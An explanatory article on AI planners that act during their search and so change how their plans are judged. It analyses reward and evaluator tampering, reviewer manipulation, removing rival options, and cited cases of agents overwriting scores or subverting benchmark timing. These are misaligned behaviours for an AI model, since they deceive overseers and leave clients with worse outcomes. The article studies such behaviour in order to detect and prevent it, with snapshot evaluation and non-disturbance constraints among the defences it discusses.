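# How AI planners can change the way their plans are judged by acting during the search

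## What does it mean for a planner to influence the verdict on its own plan?

An AI planner is a system that searches for a course of action and outputs it for others to approve or carry out. A route finder is a planner, and so is a language model when a company asks it how to move a database to a new provider. Planning in this sense is an old branch of artificial intelligence. *Automated Planning and Acting*, a textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, describes a program that uses a model of its surroundings to simulate what each action would do. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) reduces the method to prediction plus search. The program computes the state each possible action would lead to from the present state, then the states that follow from those, and looks for a sequence of actions that ends where the user wants to be. Each such sequence is a candidate plan. In the simplest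 case, all of this happens inside the computer, and nothing outside it changes until someone executes the chosen plan.

An evaluator then judges the result. The evaluator may be a person with authority to approve the plan, a second model, a test program, or a later measurement, such as whether deliveries sped up. A person or model in this role is called a reviewer, and can be informed, persuaded or pressured. When a program computes a score, the scoring environment is the software, data, records and settings that the score depends on.

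The usual order of work is search, proposal, review and execution, and programming assistants now have it built in. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant, has a "plan mode" in which the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, and the user can also send the model back to keep planning. In Anthropic's course page *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, the engineer first questions the plan (what could this break? which step is riskiest?), then files the approved version and later checks the finished code against it. Eric Drexler has proposed a similar division of labour for consequential AI work in general, in which some models make proposals, critics help choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen one.

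If a reviewer must approve each plan before it is carried out, a bad plan can be stopped before it does harm. This protection depends on the search not changing the reviewer or anything the reviewer relies on.

### Tools, agents and software that plans its own search

The hope that a planner is safe if others carry out its plans goes back at least to a May 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example, summarised in LessWrong's *Tool AI*, was Google Maps, which plots a route and shows it to the user, who does the driving. Gwern quotes Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In the first step, both calculate from an existing data set which action would maximise some parameter. In the second, the tool displays the answer, while the agent executes it. *Tools versus agents* gives an extreme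 example, in which a system asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all disease. The agent carries out the first plan, while the tool lists both and people pick the second. Karnofsky thought programmers could almost always keep the two steps separate, and a long dispute followed over whether such a tool has goals.

The weak point here is the first step, which Karnofsky described as a calculation on data already in hand. A planner that must collect its data, try out its ideas or ask people questions is acting during that step, and displaying the plan in step two instead of executing it does not prevent this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made a related objection to proposals for AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15* reproduces his reply that such a system still has to plan how it acquires its knowledge.

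The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern reproduces in a footnote. Bostrom imagines a programmer who writes down a formal criterion of success and leaves the software to find something that meets it. Trouble can arise "in the course of the software's operation", he writes, before there is any answer to inspect. Sufficiently sophisticated software manages its own search, and may begin by planning it: which areas to explore first, by what methods, what data to gather, and how to use the available computing power. The software chooses this plan by a separate criterion, such as whether the plan makes success within the allotted time probable enough. An unorthodox plan may do very well on that criterion, and Bostrom's example is one that starts by acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who might interrupt.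 If the software carries out that plan, the catastrophe happens while the user is still waiting for a proposal.

This is a thought experiment about software far more capable than any of its day, and the actions in it serve to finish the search, not to make the answer look better to whoever receives it. But the criterion also allows actions that do the latter. Suppose a solution counts as found once a reviewer approves it or a test program returns a high score. Influencing the reviewer or altering the test program then raises the probability of finding a solution, just as extra computers would. This is a small extension of Bostrom's argument that he does not make in the passage.

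### Three conditions

A planner influences the verdict on its own plan, in the sense that matters here, when three things are true together:

1. It acts before it delivers its final plan.
2. The action changes something on which the verdict depends.
3. The verdict rises because of that change, and not because the plan is better.

The first condition relies on the notion of a search-time action, which is anything a planner does before delivery that has effects outside its own computation. Ghallab and colleagues likewise do not count purely internal computation, such as adding two numbers, as an action. They concede in a footnote that the boundary is less sharp for a software actor than for a physical one. It is easy to tell whether a robot's arm has moved, but a script that a planner runs only as a check may also write a file, fill a cache or send a query to someone else's server.

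It is also not always obvious from outside whether a planner can act. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Armin Ronacher (2025) found that the file-writing tools were still present in plan mode, along with prompts reminding the model to use them only on the plan. He had expected the file tools to become read-only. Anthropic's current documentation describes firmer controls. Edits are blocked, and in many sessions a second model reviews each command during planning. The documentation also says that if the user has allowed permissions to be bypassed in a session, planning commands run without review by the second model or a request for the user's approval. Saying that a planner "only plans" can therefore mean that the software restricts it or just that the model has been instructed not to act.

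The second condition is about access. *REALab* (2020), a framework for studying tampering by systems that learn from rewards, starts from the observation that tampering is possible only where an agent can influence its own feedback mechanism. Standard models of such learning assume that it cannot. In practice it often can, because the agent and the feedback mechanism are in the same world, where the agent's actions can affect the mechanism. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers a test based on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to the reward. The same test applies to verdicts, so an email to someone who has no part in the review, and no contact with anyone who does, fails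 the second condition whatever it contains. A missing path rules out influence, but the presence of a path shows only that influence is possible.

The third condition matters most and is the hardest to apply. It requires comparing the plan's verdict with the one the same plan would have received if the planner had not intervened. One practical way to approach this is snapshot evaluation, which judges the plan against the world and the evaluator as they were before the search began. If the plan scores well only after the planner's intervention, the gain came from the intervention. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly describes tampering as an illusory gain without progress on the real objective.

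The three conditions do not require anyone to intend to influence the verdict. For example, a planner that runs a program several times while comparing options may leave data in a cache. The program it recommends then looks faster in the official timing, which makes the verdict wrong.

### The world, the reviewers and the scoring environment

A hypothetical example shows the different things a planner can change. A learned society asks a planner to recommend a venue for its annual conference. The two options are a riverside hall and a university, and the planner is about to recommend the hall.

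Suppose that during the search the planner places provisional holds on every free date at the university. The committee checks, finds the university full, and approves the hall. The planner has changed the world by removing the alternative, while the hall is no cheaper or larger than before. The case is awkward because the proposal may contain no false statement. "No other suitable venue is available" is now true, and anyone who checks it on the day will confirm it. The plan is self-fulfilling because the planner made that claim true. Gwern lists a similar worry among Bostrom's problems with question-answering AI, that a system can make the world easier to answer questions about by simplifying or controlling it.

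The planner could also leave both venues alone and, halfway through its search, write to the treasurer that the chair has already settled on the hall. The treasurer has a vote and would rather not start a quarrel, so the planner has now changed a reviewer. The message need not appear in the proposal, so another committee member could read the proposal carefully and not find it. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis about real systems, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". That case differs from planning because no one submits a plan, but it also involves altering the person whose reaction supplies the score.

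Lastly, the planner can change the scoring environment. The committee ranks venues by a weighted sum in a spreadsheet kept in a shared folder, and the planner raises the weight on distance from the railway station, a criterion on which the hall does well. The hall's score rises, although neither the venues nor the committee's opinions have changed. Evaluator tampering means changing the evaluator or its inputs so that the score rises without the work getting better. The term covers both the spreadsheet edit and the message to the treasurer.

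*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a simple example of the software kind. An agent earns reward for making paperclips, which a sensor counts. The agent can raise its reward by making more paperclips, but it can also do so without making any, by modifying the sensor to send higher numbers or modifying its own computer so that higher numbers appear where the sensor's readings arrive. This agent acts for reward and submits nothing for approval, so the example is again only closely related to a planner influencing the verdict on its plan. It still shows why protecting the formula is not enough. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that function receives. In the venue case, the first would be changing the spreadsheet's weights, and the second would be changing the distances typed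 into it.

The categories can overlap, since a false entry in a shared record may both feed a score and mislead a person who reads it. Changes can also outlast the plan they helped. Unless someone notices, the society will use the altered weights again next year. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* raises this concern about agents that rewrite their own harness, the code around a language model that gives it tools, runs its attempts and records the results. Such an agent keeps its modified components for the next round, so one corrupted check can affect every later version.

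### What the definition leaves out

A final plan can itself be persuasive or deceptive. Gwern relays a point from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a summary may omit the drawback people would care about most, or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. That is a serious problem, but it involves influence through the proposal's content rather than through actions taken during the search. One way to distinguish the two is to give the same document to a reviewer who has had no contact with the planner and who uses records the planner hasn't touched. If this reviewer also approves the plan, it did not need any help from the search, and may not have had any. If the reviewer rejects it, the original approval depended on something that happened before the plan was delivered. A planner could use both kinds of influence.

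Finding a leaked answer is also different from influencing the verdict. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a benchmark for agents that build machine-learning models, distinguishes evaluator tampering, in which the agent modifies the code that computes or reports the score, from train/test leakage, in which the training procedure reads test data it was not supposed to see. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, but only tampering changes anything the verdict depends on. After a leak, the scoring program still runs as written, but its result no longer measures what people wanted to know. Tampering leaves behind an altered evaluation script, while leakage leaves a log of forbidden file reads.

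*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of programming agents, uses a similar but broader boundary. An agent that only reads the test file has not hacked. It has hacked if it then writes code that returns the expected outputs without computing them, even though the tests are intact, or if it edits the test file, whether or not the edit helps. The three conditions exclude the memorised outputs and any edit that leaves the score unchanged.

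Planners also do ordinary fact-finding during the search, and people mostly want more of it. Google's Gemini CLI, another programming assistant, has a planning mode in which the model can read a project's files, its reported bugs and the structure of its databases. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) also describes a tool with which the model stops to ask the user about goals or missing information. The user who answers is often the one who will approve the plan, so even an innocent question may change a reviewer. If the answer leads to a plan that suits the user better, and the user approves it for that reason, the third condition fails and nothing has gone wrong. A question worded to make one option sound inevitable is a problem, but it can be hard to distinguish from an innocent question in a session's log.

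The same goes for some actions that plainly alter the world. If the planner puts a refundable hold on the riverside hall so that the date is still free when the committee meets, it has acted early and affected something the verdict depends on. It has gained nothing compared with the start of the search, when the hall was already free, but it may have gained a good deal compared with what would have happened without the hold, if another customer was about to book. Most committees would welcome the hold if someone told them about it.

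## Why would a system that only outputs plans act in the world while planning?

A system that only outputs plans usually acts while planning because it lacks information it needs to finish the plan. A route finder with a complete and current map can compare routes without driving them. The designers of early planning programs likewise assumed that each program started with a correct description of everything relevant, so any fact absent from the description was false. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, call this the closed world assumption and show how it fails in ordinary software. If a user asks for every file in a directory to be printed, the program cannot write out the plan until it has a list of the files. Their planner, XII, first plans and runs the Unix command that lists the directory, then plans a print step for each file it found, and finally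 runs those steps.

A command runs on a real machine before most of the plan exists. The textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describes this as a general pattern in which the program plans some way ahead, carries out a step, observes the result and plans again.

### Finding out a fact and making it true

A planner that acts to fill gaps in its information can make a fact true instead of finding out whether it is true. Suppose the user is looking for a file named aips.tex. Listing the directory /papers will reveal the file only if it is there. A planner could guarantee that the file is there by first moving it into /papers, but this misses the point, as Golden remarks in *Leap Before You Look*.

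A University of Washington group built UWL, a planning language in which the programmer labels each effect of an action "cause" if it changes the world or "observe" if it only provides information about it. Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992) presented UWL in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, and Golden's later language SADL extends it and uses the same labels. Pinging a machine to see whether it is running and counting the words in a file both have "observe" effects.

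Goals also have labels. "Satisfy" lets the planner bring about a condition by any available means. SADL adds "initially", which marks a goal of finding out whether the condition held when the user gave the command. An action that changes the condition cannot achieve an "initially" goal, because it only obscures whether the condition originally held. A third label, "hands-off", forbids the planner from changing the thing it applies to. Goals need to specify a time because, as Golden (1999) explains in *Acting on information*, it makes no sense to ask for the value of a changeable fact without saying when to sample it. Once the planner that recommended a conference venue has placed its holds, "was the university free when the committee asked?" and "is the university free now?" have different answers.

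The notation is exact, but an action labeled "observe" can still do harm, partly because observing often requires preparation. In XII, the listing command has a "satisfy" precondition that the directory be readable. If the planner also has a command for changing permissions, it can make a closed directory readable in order to look inside. This changes the directory's permissions, even though listing its contents changes nothing. Golden and colleagues warn that meeting the preconditions of a sensing action can take any amount of further planning.

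The people who write the labels can also make mistakes. These planners assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. If the programmer forgot that a query adds a line to an access log, the planner cannot take that line into account.

Some actions reveal a fact and change the world at the same time. In Golden's example, the goal is to learn whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15, and the obvious method is to dial it. Older theories of planning required the agent to know the combination before using the dial, which ruled this method out. Golden's planner, PUCCINI, drops this requirement. It can assume that a condition holds, act, and verify the assumption afterwards, as long as it does so before counting the goal as achieved. Given enough time, a program could try every combination this way, though Golden notes that this would be a bad idea if the safe had an alarm.

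Golden and colleagues had already encountered a more serious version of the problem. Some commands, such as the Unix command that deletes files, cannot be undone, so exploring one part of the search can make a previously reachable goal unreachable. They compare this to Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which the hero can learn what is behind a door only by opening it.

### Rules against disturbing things

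Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how to stop a planner from damaging things its instructions never mentioned. In one scenario, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint to prevent such damage.

The stronger one is *dont-disturb(C)*, where C is a condition such as "this file exists or is on the backup tape". Let W₀ be the world when the user gives the command and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every particular instance of C,

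if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

The planner does not have to repair files that were already missing, but it must not add to the damage at any step. Before it adds an action to the plan, it compares the action's effects with each constraint. If an action would delete a document with no backup, the planner can archive the document first or look for another way to free the space. If no safe way exists, it must refuse the user's request.

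The weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, applies only to Wₙ, the world after the last action. If C held at the start, it must hold again at the end, unless the user's goal requires otherwise. The *dont-disturb* constraint has no such exception. *Restore* suits tasks such as uncompressing a file to read it and then compressing it again.

The difference between *restore* and *dont-disturb* matters when someone judges a plan partway through. Let C be "the university has free dates". A venue planner could hold every date, wait for the committee to approve the riverside hall, and release the dates the next morning. This satisfies *restore* because everything is back in place by the end, even though the holds decided the vote. It violates *dont-disturb* as soon as the planner holds the last free date. Weld and Etzioni were concerned with damage, not with how plans are judged, so this application goes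 beyond their paper.

Weld and Etzioni's method also relies on strong assumptions. The planner has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. Such a planner has little reason to act during its search, so the constraints are best understood for the planners that least need them. They end by asking how to relax the assumptions.

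### Six reasons to act, and what each can change

If a company asks a planner how to move a large database to a new provider, the planner has at least six legitimate reasons to act before it answers.

The planner may need more computing power. To simulate forty migration schedules, it rents extra machines or takes a larger share of the company's own. Renting costs money, perhaps from the budget for the move. Using the company's machines can delay other people's jobs, and if the database runs on the same hardware, the search may slow the database while the planner is measuring its speed, making the old provider look worse than it is. Bostrom's example of software that starts by seizing more computers is an extreme case of this.

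The system has to look up facts, such as the size of each table and the hours when traffic is low. Lookups are the mildest kind of action, but they still use up quotas and leave entries in logs, and a heavy query can delay a customer's order.

Calling outside services goes further, because someone receives the call. Golden and colleagues describe a software agent looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80. The airline has no such fare, so the agent tries the travel agencies, and may contact the same agency several times because it appears in several directories under different numbers. To avoid wasted effort, they record when a source has given a complete answer. But the calls can also affect whoever receives them. When the database planner requests quotes, several suppliers learn that a customer is about to move, and they may change their prices in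 response.

Experiments produce information that no one has yet. The planner might send a day's worth of artificial traffic to each candidate provider, which can trigger a provider's limits on heavy users. Or it might route 1% of real customers through one of the providers. Those customers then get a different service, and their complaints or praise may reach the managers who will judge the plan.

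The planner may also ask the reviewers what they want, such as whether the finance department would accept four hours without the database. The answer can spare everyone a useless proposal, but the exchange can also leave the head of finance thinking that four hours is normal and feeling that they have already agreed to it.

Finally, the planner may try a step to see what happens, for instance by copying one table to the new provider. If the copy fails, the company has learned something with little effort. If it succeeds, the company's data is now on two systems, someone has probably opened an account, and that provider has an advantage over its competitors.

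A careful human consultant would do most of these things, and a client would complain if the consultant didn't.

### Does acting make planners better?

Gwern argues that systems confined to giving answers (tools) will lose out to systems that act (agents). An agent can do whatever a tool can do, because it can choose not to act, and it does better where actions help. Gwern adds that this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting is pointless and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Agents are also harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

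A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Gwern cites a result for a toy problem in which the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For example, suppose a valve fails above some unknown pressure between 0 and 1. Locating that threshold to within a thousandth takes on the order of a thousand tests at random pressures, but only about ten if a planner chooses each pressure to halve the remaining range. In another of Gwern's examples, a data set of random robot-arm movements would probably not contain a single successful grip, but a system that tries its best movement, observes the result and adjusts can learn to grip.

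Most of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a computer, such as which parts of an input to process, which stored examples to train on, or how large a network to build. AlphaGo, too, surpassed human players at Go by playing against itself on a simulated board. These choices improve performance without affecting a customer, a supplier or a reviewer. The argument supports acting in the world only where the missing information is outside the computer, as it is for the valve and for the price a supplier would accept. Much of what people want planned depends on such information.

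The comparison also assumes that a higher score means a better plan. Giving a planner more actions cannot lower the best score it could reach, but if some of the extra actions raise the score without improving the plan, a higher score is no longer evidence of better planning.

Gwern's second argument is economic, and it applies to supervising the search. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, making everything else infinitely fast will only double its speed. A user who must approve every command a planner runs can easily become this kind of bottleneck, and will be tempted to stop approving commands one by one. Drexler has argued that narrow tools will still win economically, so the outcome of this competition is disputed.

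### Searching a website by using it

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a program for which trying things out is the whole method. It works on websites, with tasks such as adding two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison list. An agent without search picks one action at a time and often gets stuck after a mistake. Theirs explores several branches and returns to the most promising one:

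1. A language model looks at the current page and scores it. It rates the page 1 if the task is done, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the way, and 0 otherwise, and the program averages twenty such ratings.
2. The model produces twenty suggestions for the next action, and the program keeps the five most common.
3. The program carries out each of the five on the site and puts the resulting pages on a waiting list. Each new page has its parent's score as its priority.
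4. The program takes the page with the highest priority from the list. To get back to it, the program resets the site and replays the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the position on the page.
5. It scores this page and branches again, until a page scores high enough or the program has examined twenty. Then it goes to the best page it found.

With twenty pages and five branches from each, the program can try nearly a hundred actions before settling on a path, and most of them belong to paths it abandons.

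The results are now of historical interest. With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, a benchmark that includes images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of the related WebArena. On a subset of 200 tasks, the success rate rose with more searching, from 24.5% without search to 32.0% when the agent could examine five pages and 37.0% with twenty. When Koh and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with the benchmark's own check of success, the rate rose to 43.5%, so imperfect scoring had been lowering it considerably.

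They also tried a simpler method, in which the agent completes several full attempts and the same scoring model picks the best. This levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. It also makes harmful actions harder to prevent, because each attempt must finish before the model can score it.

All of this depends on step 4. The benchmark sites are private copies of a shop, a forum and similar services, which the researchers can reset at will. Real websites can't be reset this way, so Koh and colleagues warn that a deployed version must avoid destructive actions, such as placing an order, that change a site irreversibly or are hard to undo. They suggest a classifier that blocks such actions, hand-written rules for pages that are off limits, or search inside a learned simulation of the site.

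Replay makes the danger worse than the example suggests. If a path includes an order and the site does not reset, the program places another order each time it returns to that path. Even if every order were cancelled, they would still have triggered confirmation emails, temporarily reduced the shop's stock and confused the seller. This agent is similar to the planners discussed here, but it completes the task itself, and no one reviews a plan at the end. A planner that used the same search to write a proposal would leave the same traces, but the proposal would show only the path it chose.

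Descriptions of these systems can obscure the fact that they act while planning. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) sorts web agents into those that choose one step at a time, those that search a tree and those that write the full plan first. It describes tree-search agents as predicting the pages that would follow each action and gives Koh and colleagues' program as the example, but that program visits the pages. The difference is minor for someone who only wants to know how the search is organised, but it matters to the website's owner, whose site could receive a hundred clicks during planning instead of none.

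Web agents are normally designed to act while planning. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no established web agent that planned everything before acting, so they built one. It picked the right element on a page with 89% accuracy, but their step-by-step agent followed the paths of human users more closely and completed 38.41% of tasks. An agent that plans everything ahead must either fail or plan again if a page differs from what it expected.

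### Planning modes in programming assistants

Koh and colleagues say search should be easier in programming, because a program can undo or reset its actions. This is largely true of source code. The planning modes of Claude Code and Gemini CLI still restrict the model while it plans. In effect, they turn the old distinction between "observe" and "cause" into a rule about permissions, under which the model may read the project but should not edit it.

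Editing a file is easy to classify, but running a project's tests is harder. A programmer runs tests to find out whether the code works, which makes them an observation, but a test suite may also write files, empty a test database or send messages through an outside service, and none of this is clear from the command's name. In UWL, a programmer labelled every effect in advance. A programming assistant encounters commands that no one has labelled, in projects its makers have never seen, so a fixed rule, a second model or the user has to classify each command as it comes up.

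## How can acting first make a worse plan score higher?

An action taken during the search can raise a plan's score by helping the planner find a better plan, by changing the world, or by changing the evaluator. A small formal model helps compare these effects. The model and its supplier example are invented for illustration and do not come from the literature.

The planner takes some search-time actions, *s*, and then proposes a plan, *p*. By then the world is in state *w(s)* and the evaluator is in state *e(s)*. The evaluator's state covers whatever else the verdict depends on, such as a reviewer's beliefs or the weights in a spreadsheet. The score is

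V(p; w(s), e(s)).

The client cares about the plan's true value, U(p; w(s)). The evaluator's state does not appear in U, because a supplier delivers no faster when a reviewer thinks better of it. (If announcing the plan also moves the world, w depends on p as well, which leads to what researchers call performative risk.)

A planner that seeks the highest score chooses s and p together. It looks for

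max over s of E[ max over p of V(p; w(s), e(s)) ],

where E is the average over everything that might happen. The planner picks p last, once it has seen what its actions turned up.

Only better information reliably helps the client. A planner can always ignore what it learns and propose the same plan as before, so accurate information that takes no resources to gather cannot lower the expected value of its best choice. This assumes that the score ranks plans by their true value. Changing the world can help or harm the client, since the planner might negotiate a discount or ruin the alternative. Changing the evaluator affects which plan wins without making any plan better or worse.

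In an extreme case, the score no longer depends on how good the plan is. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* describes an agent's update to its own harness in which two edited lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it, so good and bad versions then get the same score.

### Choosing between two suppliers

A client asks a planner to choose between two suppliers. Based on current information, supplier A is worth 50 to the client and supplier B is worth 60. The score is the reviewer's estimate for the chosen supplier minus the estimate for the best rejected one. If the planner does nothing during the search, it picks B and scores 60 − 50 = 10.

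Suppose the planner instead queries B's delivery record and passes the answer to the reviewer. The query shows that B is worth either 80 or 40, with equal chance. If B is worth 80, the planner picks B and scores 30. If B is worth 40, the planner picks A, which is worth 50, and scores 10. The planner's score averages 20, and the value of the client's supplier averages 65.

The planner could also place a provisional order that uses up B's stock. B is then worth only 20 to the client, so A wins with a score of 50 − 20 = 30. Or it could send the reviewer slanted references that raise the estimate of A to 85, so A wins with 85 − 60 = 25. Either way, the client gets a supplier worth 50.

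| Search-time action | Supplier proposed | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 10 | 60 |
| Query B's record | B or A, depending on the answer | 20 on average | 65 on average |
| Use up B's stock | A | 30 | 50 |
| Send slanted references for A | A | 25 | 50 |

The client would rank doing nothing second, but it has the lowest score, and the two harmful actions have the highest scores. A planner that could combine actions would score even higher by taking both harmful ones, for a total of 85 − 20 = 65.

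The harmful actions lead to a high score only if the planner also proposes A. If it uses up B's stock and proposes B anyway, it scores 20 − 50 = −30. If it proposes A without placing the order, it scores −10. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this pattern multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high total.

They also produced it in an experiment with the same structure. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to maximize its total reward, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set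 in which every test had the same right answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on good tests the researchers had held back. When they trained each step only on its own reward, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

This experiment resembles a planner influencing how its plan is judged, but it isn't an exact case, because writing the tests was part of the assigned task. The set-up was also artificial, since Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Still, the experiment shows that optimising both steps together can lower real quality even when each step has its own grader.

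### How the form of the score matters

Using up B's stock raises the plan's score only because the score is a difference. If the score were the reviewer's estimate for the chosen supplier alone, doing nothing would score 60, the query 65, the order 50 and the slanted references 85. The planner would then have no reason to damage the alternative by placing the order, but it would still have a reason to flatter its choice with slanted references.

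Competition also helps prevent this. If there were a third supplier worth 45, using up B's stock would earn A only 50 − 45 = 5, less than doing nothing, so the planner would have to disable the third supplier as well.

The result is different again if the planner only needs to reach a pass mark. If the pass mark is 10, the honest choice of B passes, so the planner gains nothing by acting during the search. Everitt and colleagues note a similar exception in their work on reward tampering, for an agent whose reward is already at its maximum in every state. But if the pass mark is 25, doing nothing fails, the query passes half the time, and either harmful action always passes.

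*InferenceBench* (2026) uses a relative score with no upper limit. AI agents try to make a language model run faster, and the score is the speedup over a baseline. One agent, based on GPT-5.3 Codex, submitted a server that reported producing 118 million tokens (pieces of text) per second. The records of the run indicated that the agent had subverted the measurement. The server also passed the quality check, with 122 correct answers out of 500. It needed at least 121.6, which is 95% of the baseline's 128. The agent interfered with the timing of its own submission, not the baseline's, but slowing the baseline would also have raised the score.

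Whether influence is worthwhile also depends on how much effort it takes. If placing the order took effort worth more than 10 points, the planner would do better with a query that took none. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) sketches a more general version of this choice. An agent with a budget B first spends an amount m on making its work harder to evaluate, then divides the remaining B − m among the things that make the work good. Spending m reduces the number of aspects of quality the evaluation covers from K₀ to K₀ − h(m).

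Wang and Huang conjecture that weak agents devote none of their budget to manipulating the evaluation (m), because productive work still brings large returns. As the budget grows, those returns shrink, and past some threshold degrading the evaluation becomes worthwhile. A more capable agent could then serve its principal worse for a while, even though its objective has not changed. Wang and Huang prove their main results only for a fixed evaluator. The threshold remains a conjecture partly because they have not shown that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with the budget. The manipulation they have in mind is producing outputs that are hard to assess, not editing the evaluator's code.

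### Judging the plan against a snapshot

Snapshot evaluation scores a plan as V(p; w₀, e₀), replacing w(s) and e(s) with the states before the search, w₀ and e₀. Supplier A now scores 50 − 60 = −10 whether the planner used up B's stock or sent slanted references, so neither action raises A's score. B scores 10, so a planner that picks the higher-scoring plan proposes B.

But this also makes the query useless. A reviewer who isn't told the result still values B at 60. If the planner finds out that B is worth only 40 and recommends A, it scores −10. If it recommends B anyway, it scores 10. It therefore always recommends B, so half the time the client gets a supplier worth 40 even though the planner had found that A was better. The expected true value falls from 65 back to 60.

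The evaluator has to use the information the search produced but exclude the changes it made. The distinction is clear for the query and the order. B was already worth 80 or 40 before the query, so the query revealed a fact about the original world that the reviewer didn't know. A better rule would have the reviewer judge plans against the original world, using everything now known about it. The query would again score 20 on average. Choosing A after the order would still score −10, because B had its stock when the search began.

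The slanted references are harder to exclude. They are also evidence about the original world, and all of them may be truthful. They mislead because the planner selected them for their effect and the reviewer doesn't account for that selection. A reviewer who did might leave the estimate at 50, but would need to know how the planner chose the references and which ones it left out.

*Resist and Update* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which language models misreport their beliefs under pressure. The method specifies in advance that genuine evidence should change a model's answers, while pressure, phrasing and prestige should not. Its baseline is the answer the same model would give without the pressure. The method worked across three families of models and also worked on an existing test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that reviews plans could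 use something similar, but a reference that is true and carefully selected is partly genuine evidence and partly the kind of influence the model should resist.

The conflict disappears when the evaluator can measure a result directly. Atinafu and Cohen score trained machine-learning models with unmodified copies of the evaluation code. The model's predictions reflect whatever the agent learned while building it, so the scoring program doesn't need that information as a separate input. A reviewer who must estimate a supplier's worth before signing a contract can't measure the result directly.

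Snapshot evaluation also gives no credit for helpful changes, such as a discount that makes B worth 70. This often matters little, because the planner can include the negotiation in its plan and carry it out after approval. But it can't postpone gathering information it needs to choose a plan, or placing a hold on a conference hall that another customer is about to book.

The second weakness is that a snapshot removes the reward for damage without penalising it. If the planner uses up B's stock and then proposes B, the snapshot score is still 10, but the client gets a supplier worth 20. The planner gets the same score as if it had proposed B without doing any damage. Preventing the damage requires a separate rule, such as Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraint.

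A gap between the score and the true value is also not enough to identify tampering. The honest query raises the score by 10 and the true value by only 5, because the score measures a margin. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for auditing AI research agents, checks for behaviour that "widens the gap between apparent success and actual validity", including changes that produce more favourable comparisons without sounder research. Its auditing model reads the agent's complete record and must cite a specific act to support each suspected problem. Atinafu and Cohen found that the reported and trusted metrics differed in 7 of 120 control runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with another, even though the agent changed nothing in those runs. They label such cases inconclusive unless they also find evidence of tampering or leaked data.

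### The paths from an action to the score

Causal influence diagrams show more precisely where the conflict lies. They are the arrow diagrams behind the earlier test for whether an agent can influence something, and Everitt and colleagues use them throughout their paper on reward tampering (revised 2021). A square stands for a decision, a diamond for something the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow from something to a decision means the agent knows it when deciding.

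In the supplier example, three paths lead from the search-time action to the score:

- action → answer to the query ⇢ choice of plan → score
- action → world → score
- action → evaluator → score

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can cause it and doing so raises its reward. The world, the evaluator and the answer to the query all pass the earlier test because each lies on a path from the action to the score.

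Everitt and colleagues add that if something can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The query's answer meets this condition as long as only the planner sees it. A false answer would lead the planner to choose badly, so the planner has no reason to produce one.

When the reviewer also sees the answer, the diagram gains an arrow from the answer to the evaluator. This creates a new path to the score that doesn't pass through the choice of plan, so the planner may now have a reason to slant the query, for example by asking only about B's late deliveries. Snapshot evaluation deletes this arrow, which protects the reviewer but also makes the information useless to them. An honest report and a slanted one affect the score through the same path, so they look the same in any diagram with these nodes.

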